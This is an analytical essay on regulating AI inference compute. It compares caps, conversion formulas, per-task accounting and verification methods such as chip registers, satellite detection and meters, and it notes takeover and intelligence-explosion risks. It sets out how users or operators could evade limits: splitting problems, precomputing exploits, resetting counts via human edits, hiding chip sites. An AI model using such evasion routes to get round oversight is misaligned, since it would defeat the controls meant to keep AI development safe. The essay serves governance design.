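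The table shows how long the example model would need for various tasks if it ran at the capped speed.

| Tokens on one task | Compute (FLOP) | Time at 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.8 × 10^18 | 0.02 seconds |
| 50 million | 9 × 10^18 | 0.09 seconds |
| 1 billion | 1.8 × 10^20 | 1.8 seconds |
| 5.5 million billion | 10^27 | 116 days |

AISI's security tests allowed up to 50 million tokens per run. A billion tokens is a million times as many as in a 1,000-token answer, and Villalobos and Atkinson thought a million-fold increase was the most that would be useful for repeated sampling when answers are easy to check. Neither cap would stop a user from using that large an increase to improve a small model's performance.

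The caps would restrain only very large systems. If OpenAI's mathematics runs used a trillion-parameter model with 100 chains of thought per problem, the larger of the two cases considered earlier, working on all 4,000 problems at once would have taken about 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That is just under the cap, and it comes that close only if a regulator counts the whole effort as one system, which depends on Aguirre's accounting definitions.

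High caps fit Aguirre's aim of preventing superintelligence, but they can't make up for the weakness of a training cap at 10^24 FLOP. A speed limit that could make up for it would have to be very low. To keep users of the example model from using more than ten million tokens on a problem in an hour, a government would have to limit them to 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP in 3,600 seconds, or 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is about half the speed of one H100. A user who could wait a day would still get 240 million tokens.

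One advantage of limiting the running of models, rather than their training, is that the limit can cover models people have already downloaded. Ord argues that rapid growth in inference would make open-weight models, which anyone can download, less important. If a model were dangerous only when run on 100,000 chips, few people with a copy could use it that way, and regulators would know where to look for those who could.

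### Converting inference into training compute

Adding the two kinds of compute together, as Aguirre's first limit does, hides most of what extra inference achieves. Ten million tokens add 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP to the example model's 10^24, so the total hardly changes even if the model performs much better. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore first convert the extra inference into the training compute that it replaces. If a model trained with T uses I on a request, and the normal amount is I₀, its effective training compute would be

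T × (I / I₀)^(1/r)

where r is the exchange rate, the orders of magnitude of inference that replace one order of training. A model would cross a legal threshold if this effective figure did. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended the rule for the EU and US thresholds, which trigger duties, and not for a ban.

They give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and put its normal inference compute at about 10^11. They describe raising this to 10^15 as an increase of three orders of magnitude and treat it as equivalent to about two orders of training compute. That gives an effective total of 10^26 FLOP, which would put the model over the EU's threshold of 10^25. But the increase is actually four orders. They may have meant 10^14, which they use a few pages earlier as an example of a three-order increase. The error makes no difference for most tasks, because they think extra inference usually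 replaces at most about two orders of training compute. For mathematics and code, their figures would make four orders of inference equivalent to two to three orders of training, for an effective total of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP.

The proposal's starting point of 10^11 FLOP is a more serious problem. The proposal defines inference compute as the amount used per request, but a model of this size needs roughly 10^11 FLOP for a single token and about 2 × 10^14 for an ordinary 1,000-token answer. Read literally, the rule would put every model trained with 10^24 FLOP above the EU threshold as soon as it wrote a few paragraphs.

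A drafter could fix this by setting the normal amount of inference at the length of an ordinary answer, 1,000 tokens. At the general rate that Pistillo and Villalobos give, the model would then reach the threshold at 10 to 32 times that amount, or 10,000 to 32,000 tokens. Reasoning models often write that much on a hard problem, so the corrected rule would still cover many models that fall below the EU's threshold today.

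Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that a developer might not find it worthwhile to avoid a threshold this way, since heavy inference makes every answer more expensive. But the expense would not deter a user with a single valuable problem. They also doubt that regulators could enforce the rule for mathematics and code, where extra inference can replace three to four orders of magnitude of training compute. A model trained with only 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP might therefore count as crossing the EU's threshold. When they wrote, fewer than 20 organisations had developed a model above 10^25 FLOP, but there were hundreds of models above 10^23 and even more above 10^22.

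### A weighted sum of logarithms

Taking the logarithm of the conversion formula gives a simple combined limit:

log10(T) + w × log10(I / I₀) ≤ L

The weight w, equal to 1/r, is the number of orders of magnitude of training compute that one order of magnitude of inference compute is worth. Because the limit uses logarithms, it applies to the product of T and a power of I rather than to their sum, so a small amount of inference compute can count for a lot. Developers could choose how to divide their allowance between training and inference.

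Suppose a government sets L at 26 and treats 1,000 tokens as the normal length of an answer. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP could then write answers of up to 1,000 tokens, while models trained with less compute could write longer ones. The table uses Ord's rule of thumb, w = 0.7, and the two ends of the range it is based on.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens allowed, w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 | w = 1 |
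|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10^25 | 100,000 | 27,000 | 10,000 |
| 10^24 | 10 million | 720,000 | 100,000 |
| 10^23 | 1 billion | 19 million | 1 million |

Unlike Aguirre's caps, this limit would restrict heavy use of a small model. It would also treat one long chain of thought the same as a thousand short attempts that used as many tokens in total. But the allowance depends heavily on the weight. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, it varies by a factor of 100 across a range of weights that current evidence can't narrow.

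No single weight suits every task, either. In AISI's tests, models stopped improving on medical questions within 16,000 tokens but were still improving on security tasks at 50 million. A limit strict enough for security would also forbid long, harmless medical answers. Drafters could use a separate weight for each field, but they would have to know what a user was working on.

The sum could include more factors. Ansari describes Watson's proposal for a weighted framework that accounts for what drives capability besides compute. In the MIRI fellowship analysis, Ruiloba Portilla suggests that a model's size matters too, because it affects how much the model gains from extra tokens. Each added factor might make the measure more accurate, but regulators would have to estimate its weight, and developers could dispute the estimate.

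### A lower threshold for reasoning models

Regulators could set two thresholds in training FLOP, with the lower one for models that developers have post-trained for heavy inference. They would then not need to measure anyone's use. If the threshold for ordinary models stayed at 10^25, the one for reasoning models might be 10^23, using the working margin of 100 from the exchange rates. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, is below the ordinary threshold but would be above the one for reasoning models. Developers know how they trained a model, so this rule could apply before anyone uses it.

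The rule would not cover repeated sampling, which works with any language model. A user could have an ordinary model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP make 10,000 attempts at a problem. Someone other than the original developer could also add the reasoning training later. This training took only about 1% to 10% as much compute as pre-training for the first reasoning models, so it might take little compute to turn a model that complied with the higher threshold into one that should have been held to the lower threshold.

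The distinction also matters less each year, since most leading models now receive reasoning training. Once nearly all do, two thresholds have almost the same effect as lowering the threshold for everyone. A single lower threshold would be simpler to enforce and would also cover repeated sampling.

### Declared budgets

Another approach is to ask developers how much inference they allow and then test the model at that level. *The Inference Gap*, a paper by Caparelli Piochi for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes adding both requirements to the EU's code of practice, along with a third on keeping records of a model's reasoning.

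Caparelli Piochi first notes that a model below a training threshold can match leading models if it uses enough inference. The proposal would therefore require companies to declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can choose for a single call, and to support the declaration with signed specifications and logs. Safety tests at a fixed budget can also miss what a model does with a larger one, so companies would have to test for dangerous capabilities at the declared maximum. Finally, outsiders often can't see a model's chain of thought, so for high-risk uses companies would have to record it in full and let auditors read it on request.

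None of this requires a research breakthrough, and testers would know from declared budgets how many tokens to allow. But a limit on each call is a poor guide to the total for a task because, as Caparelli Piochi points out, an agent can call a model hundreds of times on one task. If each call allows 100,000 tokens, 500 calls can use 50 million, and a test of a single call would miss most of what the agent could do. A useful declaration would have to cover all the tokens a customer can use on a task, which a company may not be able to work out from separate calls.

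Caparelli Piochi also writes that an agent's total inference can far exceed the compute used to train its model. That can be true of a model's work for all its users combined, but hardly of a single task. For the example model, even 50 million tokens take only a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. A rule that applies only when inference is large compared with training would therefore miss most of the problem.

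The proposal has acknowledged limits. A company can control budgets only when it runs the model itself. For downloadable models, Caparelli Piochi would require the documentation to state a budget, but users could still exceed it. The reforms don't cover models that learn from a stronger model's outputs. Chain-of-thought logs are useful only if they reflect how the model reached its answer, which researchers can't yet guarantee.

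Another drawback of putting the tests in the EU code is that its safety chapter mostly covers models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The tests would therefore usually not apply to models below that threshold that match leading ones through heavy inference. Such models are the first problem on Caparelli Piochi's list.

### Why MIRI leaves inference alone

The MIRI team set a much lower training threshold than the EU but chose not to limit inference on models that predate its proposed treaty. It counted 50 to 100 existing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, many of them available for download. Governments can't recall those models, but according to the notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they can stop people from changing them substantially through further training. The treaty therefore sets a separate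 limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which would also restrict attempts to teach old models to reason for longer.

The team also wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI. The conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds that controls on inference would have to be more invasive than controls on training. But the team thinks governments would have to control both if someone had already trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe when run, or one that could automate much of AI development. The treaty therefore depends on governments acting before such a model exists. That assumption has become less secure since the team published its draft in late 2025, because many people now credit AI agents with speeding up Anthropic's research.

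The team cites reasoning models as an early sign that large training runs may become less necessary, and warns that a new method that made much better use of inference would pose a major risk to the treaty. Yet the treaty's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes those that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. Better methods of this kind could make old models more capable without new training.

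The treaty's rule on chips limits inference indirectly, because nobody could own a cluster faster than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. But at full speed, the example model could write about 87,000 tokens per second on 16 H100s, or 50 billion in a week. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limit on cluster size for 30 days, and the treaty's governing council could then extend the change. This would do little to stop a user working on a single problem, because the model could write about three billion tokens in a week on even one H100.

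### Moving compute to customers

Aguirre would cap inference and MIRI would tolerate it, but some people who want to slow AI development would have companies do more of it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. This includes experiments, training better models, generating data for them, and internal inference that supports this work. The company could use the rest for serving customers, safety research and monitoring misuse. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% of the company's compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Independent auditors would check the figures. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) considers this step crucial to nearly every plan for slowing AI.

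Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly speeding up its own development) by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put stronger rules in place.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes an earlier version that sets minimum shares of compute instead of a cap. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, which would leave at most 5% for improving its models. If the minimum for customers were 100%, the plan would work like a pause on training, but the company could still earn money from its existing models.

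These plans treat inference for customers as safer because it doesn't directly produce a better model. This reasoning holds only if the results aren't used for training. Otherwise a company could train its next model on the outputs from customers' requests, or pay an outside firm to run its models on problems, select the best answers and sell them back. The AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data. Larsen and Dean instead count customer inference towards the capabilities share if its results are used for training.

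Even a strict separation leaves companies some ways to make progress. A company could generate large amounts of training data before the rule takes effect and use it once training is allowed again. Its engineers could also keep making inference more efficient, so that the same chips serve more customers or produce longer answers.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, give another reason for not counting customer use as capabilities research: outside access spreads power more widely and lets the public learn what the models can do. They would still rather count too many activities than too few, because companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their work.

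The plans also assume that the models on offer are safe for customers to run at length. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers get about 2.7 times as much compute as before. The increase hardly matters to a lone attacker, who needs only a tiny share of a company's chips to spend 50 million tokens, but it matters more for projects that need many chips. If a model is good enough at AI research, customers running thousands of copies could carry on some of the work that the company had to cut, and the company would report that work in its disclosures as serving customers.

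An alternative to capping inference is to limit what people use it for. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo discuss deployment lags, which would bar models from doing AI research until they are a set number of months old. They consider compute caps about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows progress immediately while a lag has more effect later. A lag that applied only to a company's own staff would still let customers use the newest models for AI research. Enforcing a lag on customers as well would require someone to judge from a model's activity whether it was doing AI research.

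## Whether an inference limit can be defined

A limit on inference needs a unit to apply to, such as a cluster or a task, and a rule for which computations belong to that unit. Of the proposals to cap or count inference, Aguirre's has the most detailed accounting rules. They work well for measuring the computation that went into one answer. But the shortcut Aguirre suggests for everyday use measures the speed of a whole cluster, which is a poor guide to what the cluster can achieve on any one problem.

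### Aguirre's definitions

The appendixes to Keep the Future Human start from the "compute causal graph" of an output, which is the set of all computations that could have changed the output if their results had been different. Suppose a user has a model answer a question 100 times, and a program returns the most common answer. The graph includes the model's training computation and all 100 attempts, since any attempt could have changed which answer was most common. It does not include a stranger's conversation on the same chips, because changing that conversation would not change the answer. Aguirre would count a computation unless there was a clear reason to think it had no effect.

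Output Compute is the total compute in this graph, and nearly all of it comes from training. A rule meant to restrict inference would therefore have to count only the inference compute, which is 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP when the 90-billion-parameter example model makes 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each.

If an AI wrote part of the input, the count also includes the computation that produced that part, and the computation behind any AI-written input to it, back to the point where a human made a "significant change". The count for a model trained on another model's outputs includes the training compute of both, which closes the gap that EU rules leave for distilled models.

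The Inference Compute Rate is the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the previous one. If each token is an output and the example model writes 100 per second, the rate is 1.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Aguirre also describes the rate as the change in Output Compute from one output to the next. The two descriptions agree when each output builds on the one before, as the tokens of an answer do, but not when the outputs are unrelated. If one answer takes 10^15 FLOP of inference and the next, for another customer, takes 10^14, Output Compute falls and the second description gives a negative rate. A legal text should count only the compute used to produce the new output.

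### A million users or one problem

Calculating a causal graph for every answer would be a lot of work, so Aguirre approximates the Inference Compute Rate of a steadily running model as the speed of the cluster it runs on.

Suppose a cluster runs a million copies of the example model, each writing 100 tokens per second. This takes 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, the full speed of about 18,000 H100s. In an hour, each copy writes 360,000 tokens. If the copies serve a million people with separate problems, each answer uses 6.5 × 10^16 FLOP of inference compute. If they all work on one person's problem and a program picks the best result, that answer uses 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, each of the separate users will almost certainly fail, but the single user has a 63% chance of succeeding, provided the program can recognise a right answer.

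The cluster runs at the same speed whether it is processing attempts at one problem or strangers' conversations, so the approximation can't distinguish the two. The causal graph can distinguish them, because only the attempts affect the final answer. Ord describes the same trade-off for companies, which can serve fewer requests at once when each request uses more inference.

Limits on other units go wrong in other ways.

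| What the limit applies to | Ordinary use it would block | Heavy use it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | A big chat service that gives short answers | One problem run for months, or spread over several clusters |
| Model | A popular model with many light users | Several models working on one problem |
| User | A company with many small jobs | One person with many accounts |
| Task | A long but harmless job | A hard problem split into smaller tasks |
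| Output | An assistant that builds on a year of its own notes | An answer that a person has edited along the way |

Even the boundary of a cluster is hard to draw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the test in the revoked US executive order, which covered clusters with both more than 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. The networking condition makes sense for training, where chips constantly exchange large amounts of data. But repeated sampling needs almost no communication, since each attempt is independent and produces only a little text. An operator could avoid such a rule by splitting the same chips among ten buildings with ordinary internet connections.

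A per-model limit on inference compute depends on what counts as one model. If all copies count together, the limit constrains whichever model is most popular. If each copy counts separately, an operator can get around the limit by running more copies. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, identifies a related weakness in the EU AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose AI cover "models" and not "systems". Caputo thinks this wording was reasonable when the EU drafted the Act but is a liability now that agents and multi-part systems may replace single models as major sources of risk.

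Ansari surveyed the documentation of four large providers and found that all of them already set quotas for each organisation, user or access key, and could change them without building anything new. But companies set these quotas to manage demand and prevent abuse. In May 2026, Anthropic's lowest listed tier allowed 30,000 input tokens per minute, or 43 million per day, which is close to the 50 million combined input and output tokens that AISI allowed for each run of its security tests. The highest tier allowed up to 10 million per minute. A quota low enough to restrict work on one hard problem would also stop a small business from handling its daily email, and a determined user could open more accounts.

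A limit per task would come closer to what a regulator cares about, but someone has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. A user could divide a proof into 20 lemmas and submit each as a separate task. Ord warns that a threshold including inference would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself, and calls this a different and more challenging kind of threshold.

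Aguirre's definition handles the 20 lemmas well. The finished proof depends on all of them, so its causal graph includes the work on each one, however the user divided it. But counting all the work an output depends on also penalises any assistant with a long memory. If an assistant based on the example model processed 10 million tokens a day and built on its earlier notes, it would reach a limit of 10^20 FLOP of inference per output on the 56th day. After that, even an answer to a trivial question would break the rule, unless the operator could show that the old notes had no influence on it.

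### Rate against total

A rate limit sets a minimum time for any amount of computation:

shortest time = total compute / permitted rate

About ten H100s at full speed perform 10^16 FLOP/s. At that rate, 10^21 FLOP takes 28 hours and 10^24 FLOP takes just over three years. A user willing to wait can reach either total, and whether the delay reduces the risk depends on the kind of danger.

Speed matters most when people have to respond in time. If an AI attacks a computer network, defenders who need an hour to notice and disconnect a machine have a chance of stopping an attack that takes a day, but not one that takes a minute. Total compute matters more when an attacker can prepare in private. Someone looking for a flaw in widely used software may not mind whether the search takes a day or a month, as long as nobody fixes the flaw in the meantime.

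A limit in FLOP/s is awkward even for the first kind of danger. AISI's simulated 32-step attack took at least 30 million tokens, or about 5.4 × 10^18 FLOP for a model the size of the example. Slowing the attack to the 20 hours a human expert would need would require a limit of 7.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. No government could apply such a low limit to an entire commercial AI service.

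A limit in FLOP/s is better at restricting how many copies of a model can work at once than how fast each copy runs. At 10^16 FLOP/s, an operator could run about 550 copies of the example model at 100 tokens per second each, or five copies at 10,000 tokens per second each if the hardware were fast enough. A limit on the speed of each copy would more directly address the concern that an AI could think and act faster than people can follow. So would a rule that an agent must wait for a person's approval before certain actions, and Ansari found that providers already offer approval steps.

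A rate limit can also give governments time to react to cheating. *AI breakout time*, an essay about how to enforce a pause in AI development, argues for defining the threshold by how long a skilled team would need to get past it, rather than as a fixed limit on chips or training compute. For inference, this would mean choosing a rate low enough to give inspectors time to find and stop an illegal project. Suppose that 10^22 FLOP on one problem would be dangerous and that inspectors need 30 days. The limit would then be about 3.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or four H100s at full speed. But nobody knows how much compute on one problem would be dangerous, and the amount would differ from one kind of problem to another.

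### Stored results and divided work

An operator can get around a rate limit by doing the work in advance. An attacker could look for software flaws at a permitted speed for a month, store the exploits and use them all within an hour. The rate of compute use would stay within the limit even during the attack. Output Compute would include the compute used during the month of preparation, because the exploits depend on it.

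Counting stored work in full has odd effects on harmless services, though. Suppose a company uses 10^21 FLOP to build a library of mathematical results, and a million customers each look up one. Under Aguirre's cautious rule, every lookup counts as using the full 10^21 FLOP unless the company can show that the other entries made no difference. Providers also save computation by processing a long document once and reusing the result for later questions. If 1,000 answers draw on the same document, each answer's total includes all of that processing. This correctly measures what went into each answer, but adding up the totals would greatly exaggerate how much computation the chips did, so a regulator would need separate figures for outputs and for machines.

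Dividing work among operators causes the opposite problem. A user could buy 1,000 attempts from each of ten companies and select the best of the 10,000. The causal graph of the result includes all ten sets of attempts, but each company knows only about its own. Aguirre's plan to attach a signed total to every output would help if the user made the selection with another monitored AI, but an ordinary program on a laptop would produce no regulated output on which to record the total.

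### Where a human steps in

The recursive count needs a stopping point. Otherwise, the total for a model that read a news article would include the computation of any AI that had helped the journalist. Aguirre stops the count where a human has made a significant change to the input. Similarly, Aguirre says that if people train several models and use human judgement to discard most of them, the discarded models don't count towards the total of the one they keep.

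The same rule would be a serious weakness if it covered attempts at a problem. Suppose the example model makes 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. If a program picks the best, all of them count, for 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, but if a person picks it, only that one counts, for 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP, even though the answer is equally good. The exemption also conflicts with the definition of the causal graph. If a rejected attempt had been better, the person would have chosen it, so every attempt could have changed the result.

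People read slowly, which limits how far anyone could exploit this. At two minutes per attempt, judging 1,000 attempts takes 33 hours and judging a million takes 33,000 hours. A program could first reduce a million attempts to 20 finalists, each the best of 50,000, and leave the last choice to a person. The official count would then fall from a million attempts to 50,000, a factor of 20. The official count can shrink by a factor no larger than the number of candidates a person judges.

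Editing is a bigger problem because it can reset the count to zero. If a mathematician rewrites one step of a half-finished proof, the model's next answer starts from an input that a human has changed. If that change is "significant", a term Aguirre doesn't define, the earlier computation no longer counts, and the mathematician can do the same again the next day.

A drafter could fix this by ignoring who does the selecting and editing. The count would then include all the inference someone gathers for one piece of work, except the inference behind material that was already public. A novelist who asked for 50 drafts of a chapter would have a larger total, but still a tiny one. However, a user could keep earlier inference out of the count by publishing intermediate results and then reusing them as public material, a gap similar to the one in the EU's rules on synthetic data.

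### What one operation buys

Even with the boundaries settled, a FLOP is a less uniform unit than it seems. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues argue that any measure of a model's performance should include inference, but note that not everyone agrees on how to measure compute and that some companies don't track exactly how much they use.

Numerical precision is one source of disagreement. Models can run with numbers stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and chips that support the shorter formats perform more operations per second with them. In a note, Keep the Future Human equates Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s with roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 100 of its newer B200s. Much of that tenfold difference probably comes from counting the B200s at a lower precision. If a rule rates chips by their 16-bit speed, an operator who switches to 4-bit numbers might get about four times as many tokens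 from the same permitted chips, perhaps with slightly worse answers. California's vetoed bill SB 1047, as Pistillo and Villalobos quote it, counted "integer or floating-point operations". This wording would stop developers from avoiding the limit by changing the type of number, but it would still count a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. A rule should therefore state the precision or weight each operation by its number of bits.

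Models that activate only some of their parameters for each token can also generate more tokens within a compute limit than dense models of the same size. With 10^17 FLOP, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b could generate about 10 million tokens, while a dense model with the same 120 billion parameters could generate about 420,000. This gap exists even when the FLOP are counted accurately.

Counting tokens instead would be easier, since Ansari found that providers already report them for every request and list reasoning tokens separately. But a model with a trillion active parameters does about 200 times as much computation per token as gpt-oss-120b. A token limit would therefore favour the largest models, which is the opposite of what a government wants if it also caps training.

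Larsen and Dean avoid counting FLOP in their plan to restrict capabilities research. Companies would log the hours that each chip works and use published ratios to convert them into a common unit, such as H100-hours. This suits their plan because the limit is a share of one company's compute, so an error in a ratio cancels out if the company uses the same mix of chips for everything. The error would remain in a limit on how much compute someone may use on one problem.

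Better software lets each unit of compute achieve more. Ord's early-2025 estimate of falling costs, excluding the part due to cheaper chips, implies that the same number of operations achieves almost three times as much each year as it did the year before. Price data from 2026 suggest even faster progress. At a threefold gain per year, a fixed limit becomes more than 20 times looser in three years.

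Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit to make up for better algorithms, or raise it if that proved safe. But regular cuts would affect some users more than others. If a government set the limit at 9 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 50 million tokens for the example model, and cut it at the rate implied by Ord's estimate, the limit would be about 4 × 10^17 FLOP after three years. Someone with the latest software could do as much as before, while someone still using the original model would be limited to about two million tokens.

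A limit on a measured result, like the one OpenAI proposed for pre-training loss, would not need these cuts. But inference has no such measure, because a model's loss stays the same however long a user runs it.

### Erring on the strict side

People who want to slow AI research face a similar problem of definition. Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a definition of "capabilities activities", the work whose compute they would restrict. Restricting that work should substantially slow AI progress. The definition should still work when companies relabel or rearrange their activities to avoid it. It should also be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on most cases, even if they disagree about how much a particular activity helps AI progress.

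They point out that counting everything an AI company does would meet all three requirements, but they propose a narrower definition so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety research and for customers. They would drop the exemptions for narrow safety work or product development if these proved too hard to judge. In doubtful cases they would rather count too much than too little, but they consider activities that use little compute unimportant.

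Larsen and Dean count any compute that improves capabilities at all, even if the work also makes AI safer. They admit that a precise definition is hard, but think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't use its exempt compute to greatly improve capabilities.

The strict approach can be applied to inference by treating doubtful cases as one task. For example, all the requests a customer makes in a day could count together. This rule would be simple, and customers could no longer avoid the limit by splitting a problem into parts. But a company with 2,000 employees who each used 100,000 tokens a day would use 200 million, four times a limit of 50 million. Mistakes in an inference rule would affect everyone who uses a model for ordinary work, while a definition of capabilities activities affects a handful of AI companies with staff to deal with it.

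Exempting small amounts of compute would fail more badly, because an exemption large enough to cover ordinary customers would also cover the attacker. Such an exemption is reasonable for AI research, where a project that uses a tiny share of a company's chips seldom changes how fast the company advances. But a small amount of inference can be enough for an attack. One H100 at full speed could process 50 million tokens with the example model in about two and a half hours.

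Treating doubtful cases strictly therefore works for inference only at large scale. A rule that covered systems faster than 10^18 FLOP/s would apply to organisations with about a thousand H100s, which would have the resources to contest doubtful cases. It would not restrict a single user working on one hard problem.

### A definition for each purpose

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found general agreement among participants that AI rules need several types of threshold, each with its own purpose and measure. For example, one might determine which systems need closer examination, and another whether a developer should pause. Inference also needs several thresholds, because no single definition covers both speed and depth.

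The best way to restrict how much AI can operate at once is to limit the combined speed of all the chips one operator controls, at a stated numerical precision and regardless of how fast the connections between them are. This is a poor measure of what any user can achieve, but there would be few cases where it was unclear whether an operator was over the limit. It could work as a hard cap if the number were high, though its main benefit would be extra time.

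The best definition for limiting inference that makes up for a low training cap is the inference part of Output Compute, without resetting the count whenever a person edits or selects outputs. It distinguishes a million small conversations from one enormous effort, and it still works when a user splits a problem into pieces. It is better suited to triggering a review than to a ban, because ordinary customers can obtain the amounts that matter for security. A company that runs a model for its customers could estimate the total from each account's history, and ask what the work was for when one project used an unusual amount. Quotas for each user could be a rough substitute where the company can't tell which requests belong together.

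Neither definition gives a workable ban at tens of millions of tokens, where inference already begins to make up for missing training. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own chips, no company adds up the requests, so only a limit on the chips themselves could apply.

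## Whether an inference limit can be verified

A limit on inference is useful only if inspectors can check whether people comply. They would need to know which AI chips exist, how fast they are, whether they are being used to train models or run them, which model is running, and how much computation goes to each task. Inspectors can already locate large groups of chips, and researchers are quickly getting better at checking what those chips do. But nobody has a reliable way to measure the computation used for one task, which an inference limit would need to control to make up for a low training cap.

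| What inspectors need to know | Main ways to check | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips exist and where | Registers, inspections, location checks, satellite images | Works for large sites, much harder below about 10,000 H100s |
| How fast they run | Counting chips, power meters, meters inside chips | Inspectors can work out top speed from a count; secure meters inside chips need years of work |
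| Whether they train or run models | Power and network patterns, bandwidth limits | Promising in tests |
| Which model they run | Re-running samples, cryptographic proof, certified hardware | Prototypes |
| How much computation goes to one task | Company logs | Needs an honest company that can tell which requests belong together |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into declared and undeclared computing. Inspectors have to check that a country's declared work is what the country says it is, that its known data centres do nothing else, and that it has no hidden ones. The paper describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews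 with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think that countries could eventually be confident in such checks, but that cheats could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

They also limit the scope to thousands of chips used for several months, to leave small users alone. Two thousand chips running for two months provide about 2.9 million chip-hours. A run of 50 million tokens with the example model takes one H100 only two and a half hours, so a system designed to detect the larger use could easily miss it.

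The field of AI workload verification is small but growing. A workshop in May 2026 drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on the technology. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools aren't ready to use. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work, including inference.

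### Finding the chips

AI chips are easier to track than software because few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Governments could give every new chip a number at the factory and keep a register of where it goes. Ansari's April 2026 survey of hardware controls rates registers as achievable in the near term.

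Inspectors can also visit a data centre, count its chips, and install cameras to make sure no one removes any. Scher and Thiergart say in a 2024 MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that this could begin immediately if governments allowed access.

A chip can also help prove its location from a distance. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The check depends on the key staying secret.

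Chips sold before a register begins are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Inspectors could probably trace many of the rest, but on the order of a million might remain unaccounted for.

Large sites are easy to spot even without records. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks unusual for the size of the building. One program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and uses as much power as a mid-sized business.

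The table compares these sizes with the speed limits in several proposals, including the plan *A Narrow Path*, whose thresholds Koopmanschap and Barten list alongside Aguirre's and MIRI's. The last column assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

| Proposed threshold | H100s at full speed | Approximate power | Could outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, hard cap: 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Yes |
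| *A Narrow Path*, hard cap: 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Usually |
| Aguirre, reporting: 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Much harder |
| *A Narrow Path*, licensing: 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 100 kilowatts | Very unlikely from physical signs |
| MIRI, monitoring: 16 H100s | 16 | 16 kilowatts | Very unlikely from physical signs |

If a country actively hides a site, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out 10,000 or even 100,000 undetected H100s, though they think the larger number would be difficult to conceal. Their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. A high cap on speed therefore looks enforceable against most hidden sites, but enforcing a low one would depend mainly on tracking chips from the factory and on whistleblowers.

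### Meters and licences

Inspectors can calculate the most a site could compute by counting its chips and multiplying by each chip's top speed. That is enough to enforce a limit on total capacity, but a limit on how much the chips actually compute would require metering their use.

Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs and how much data it moves. But they exist to help engineers find faults, and the chip's firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. One alternative spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Another puts a separate processor next to the chip, inside a case that erases the processor's secrets if someone opens it.

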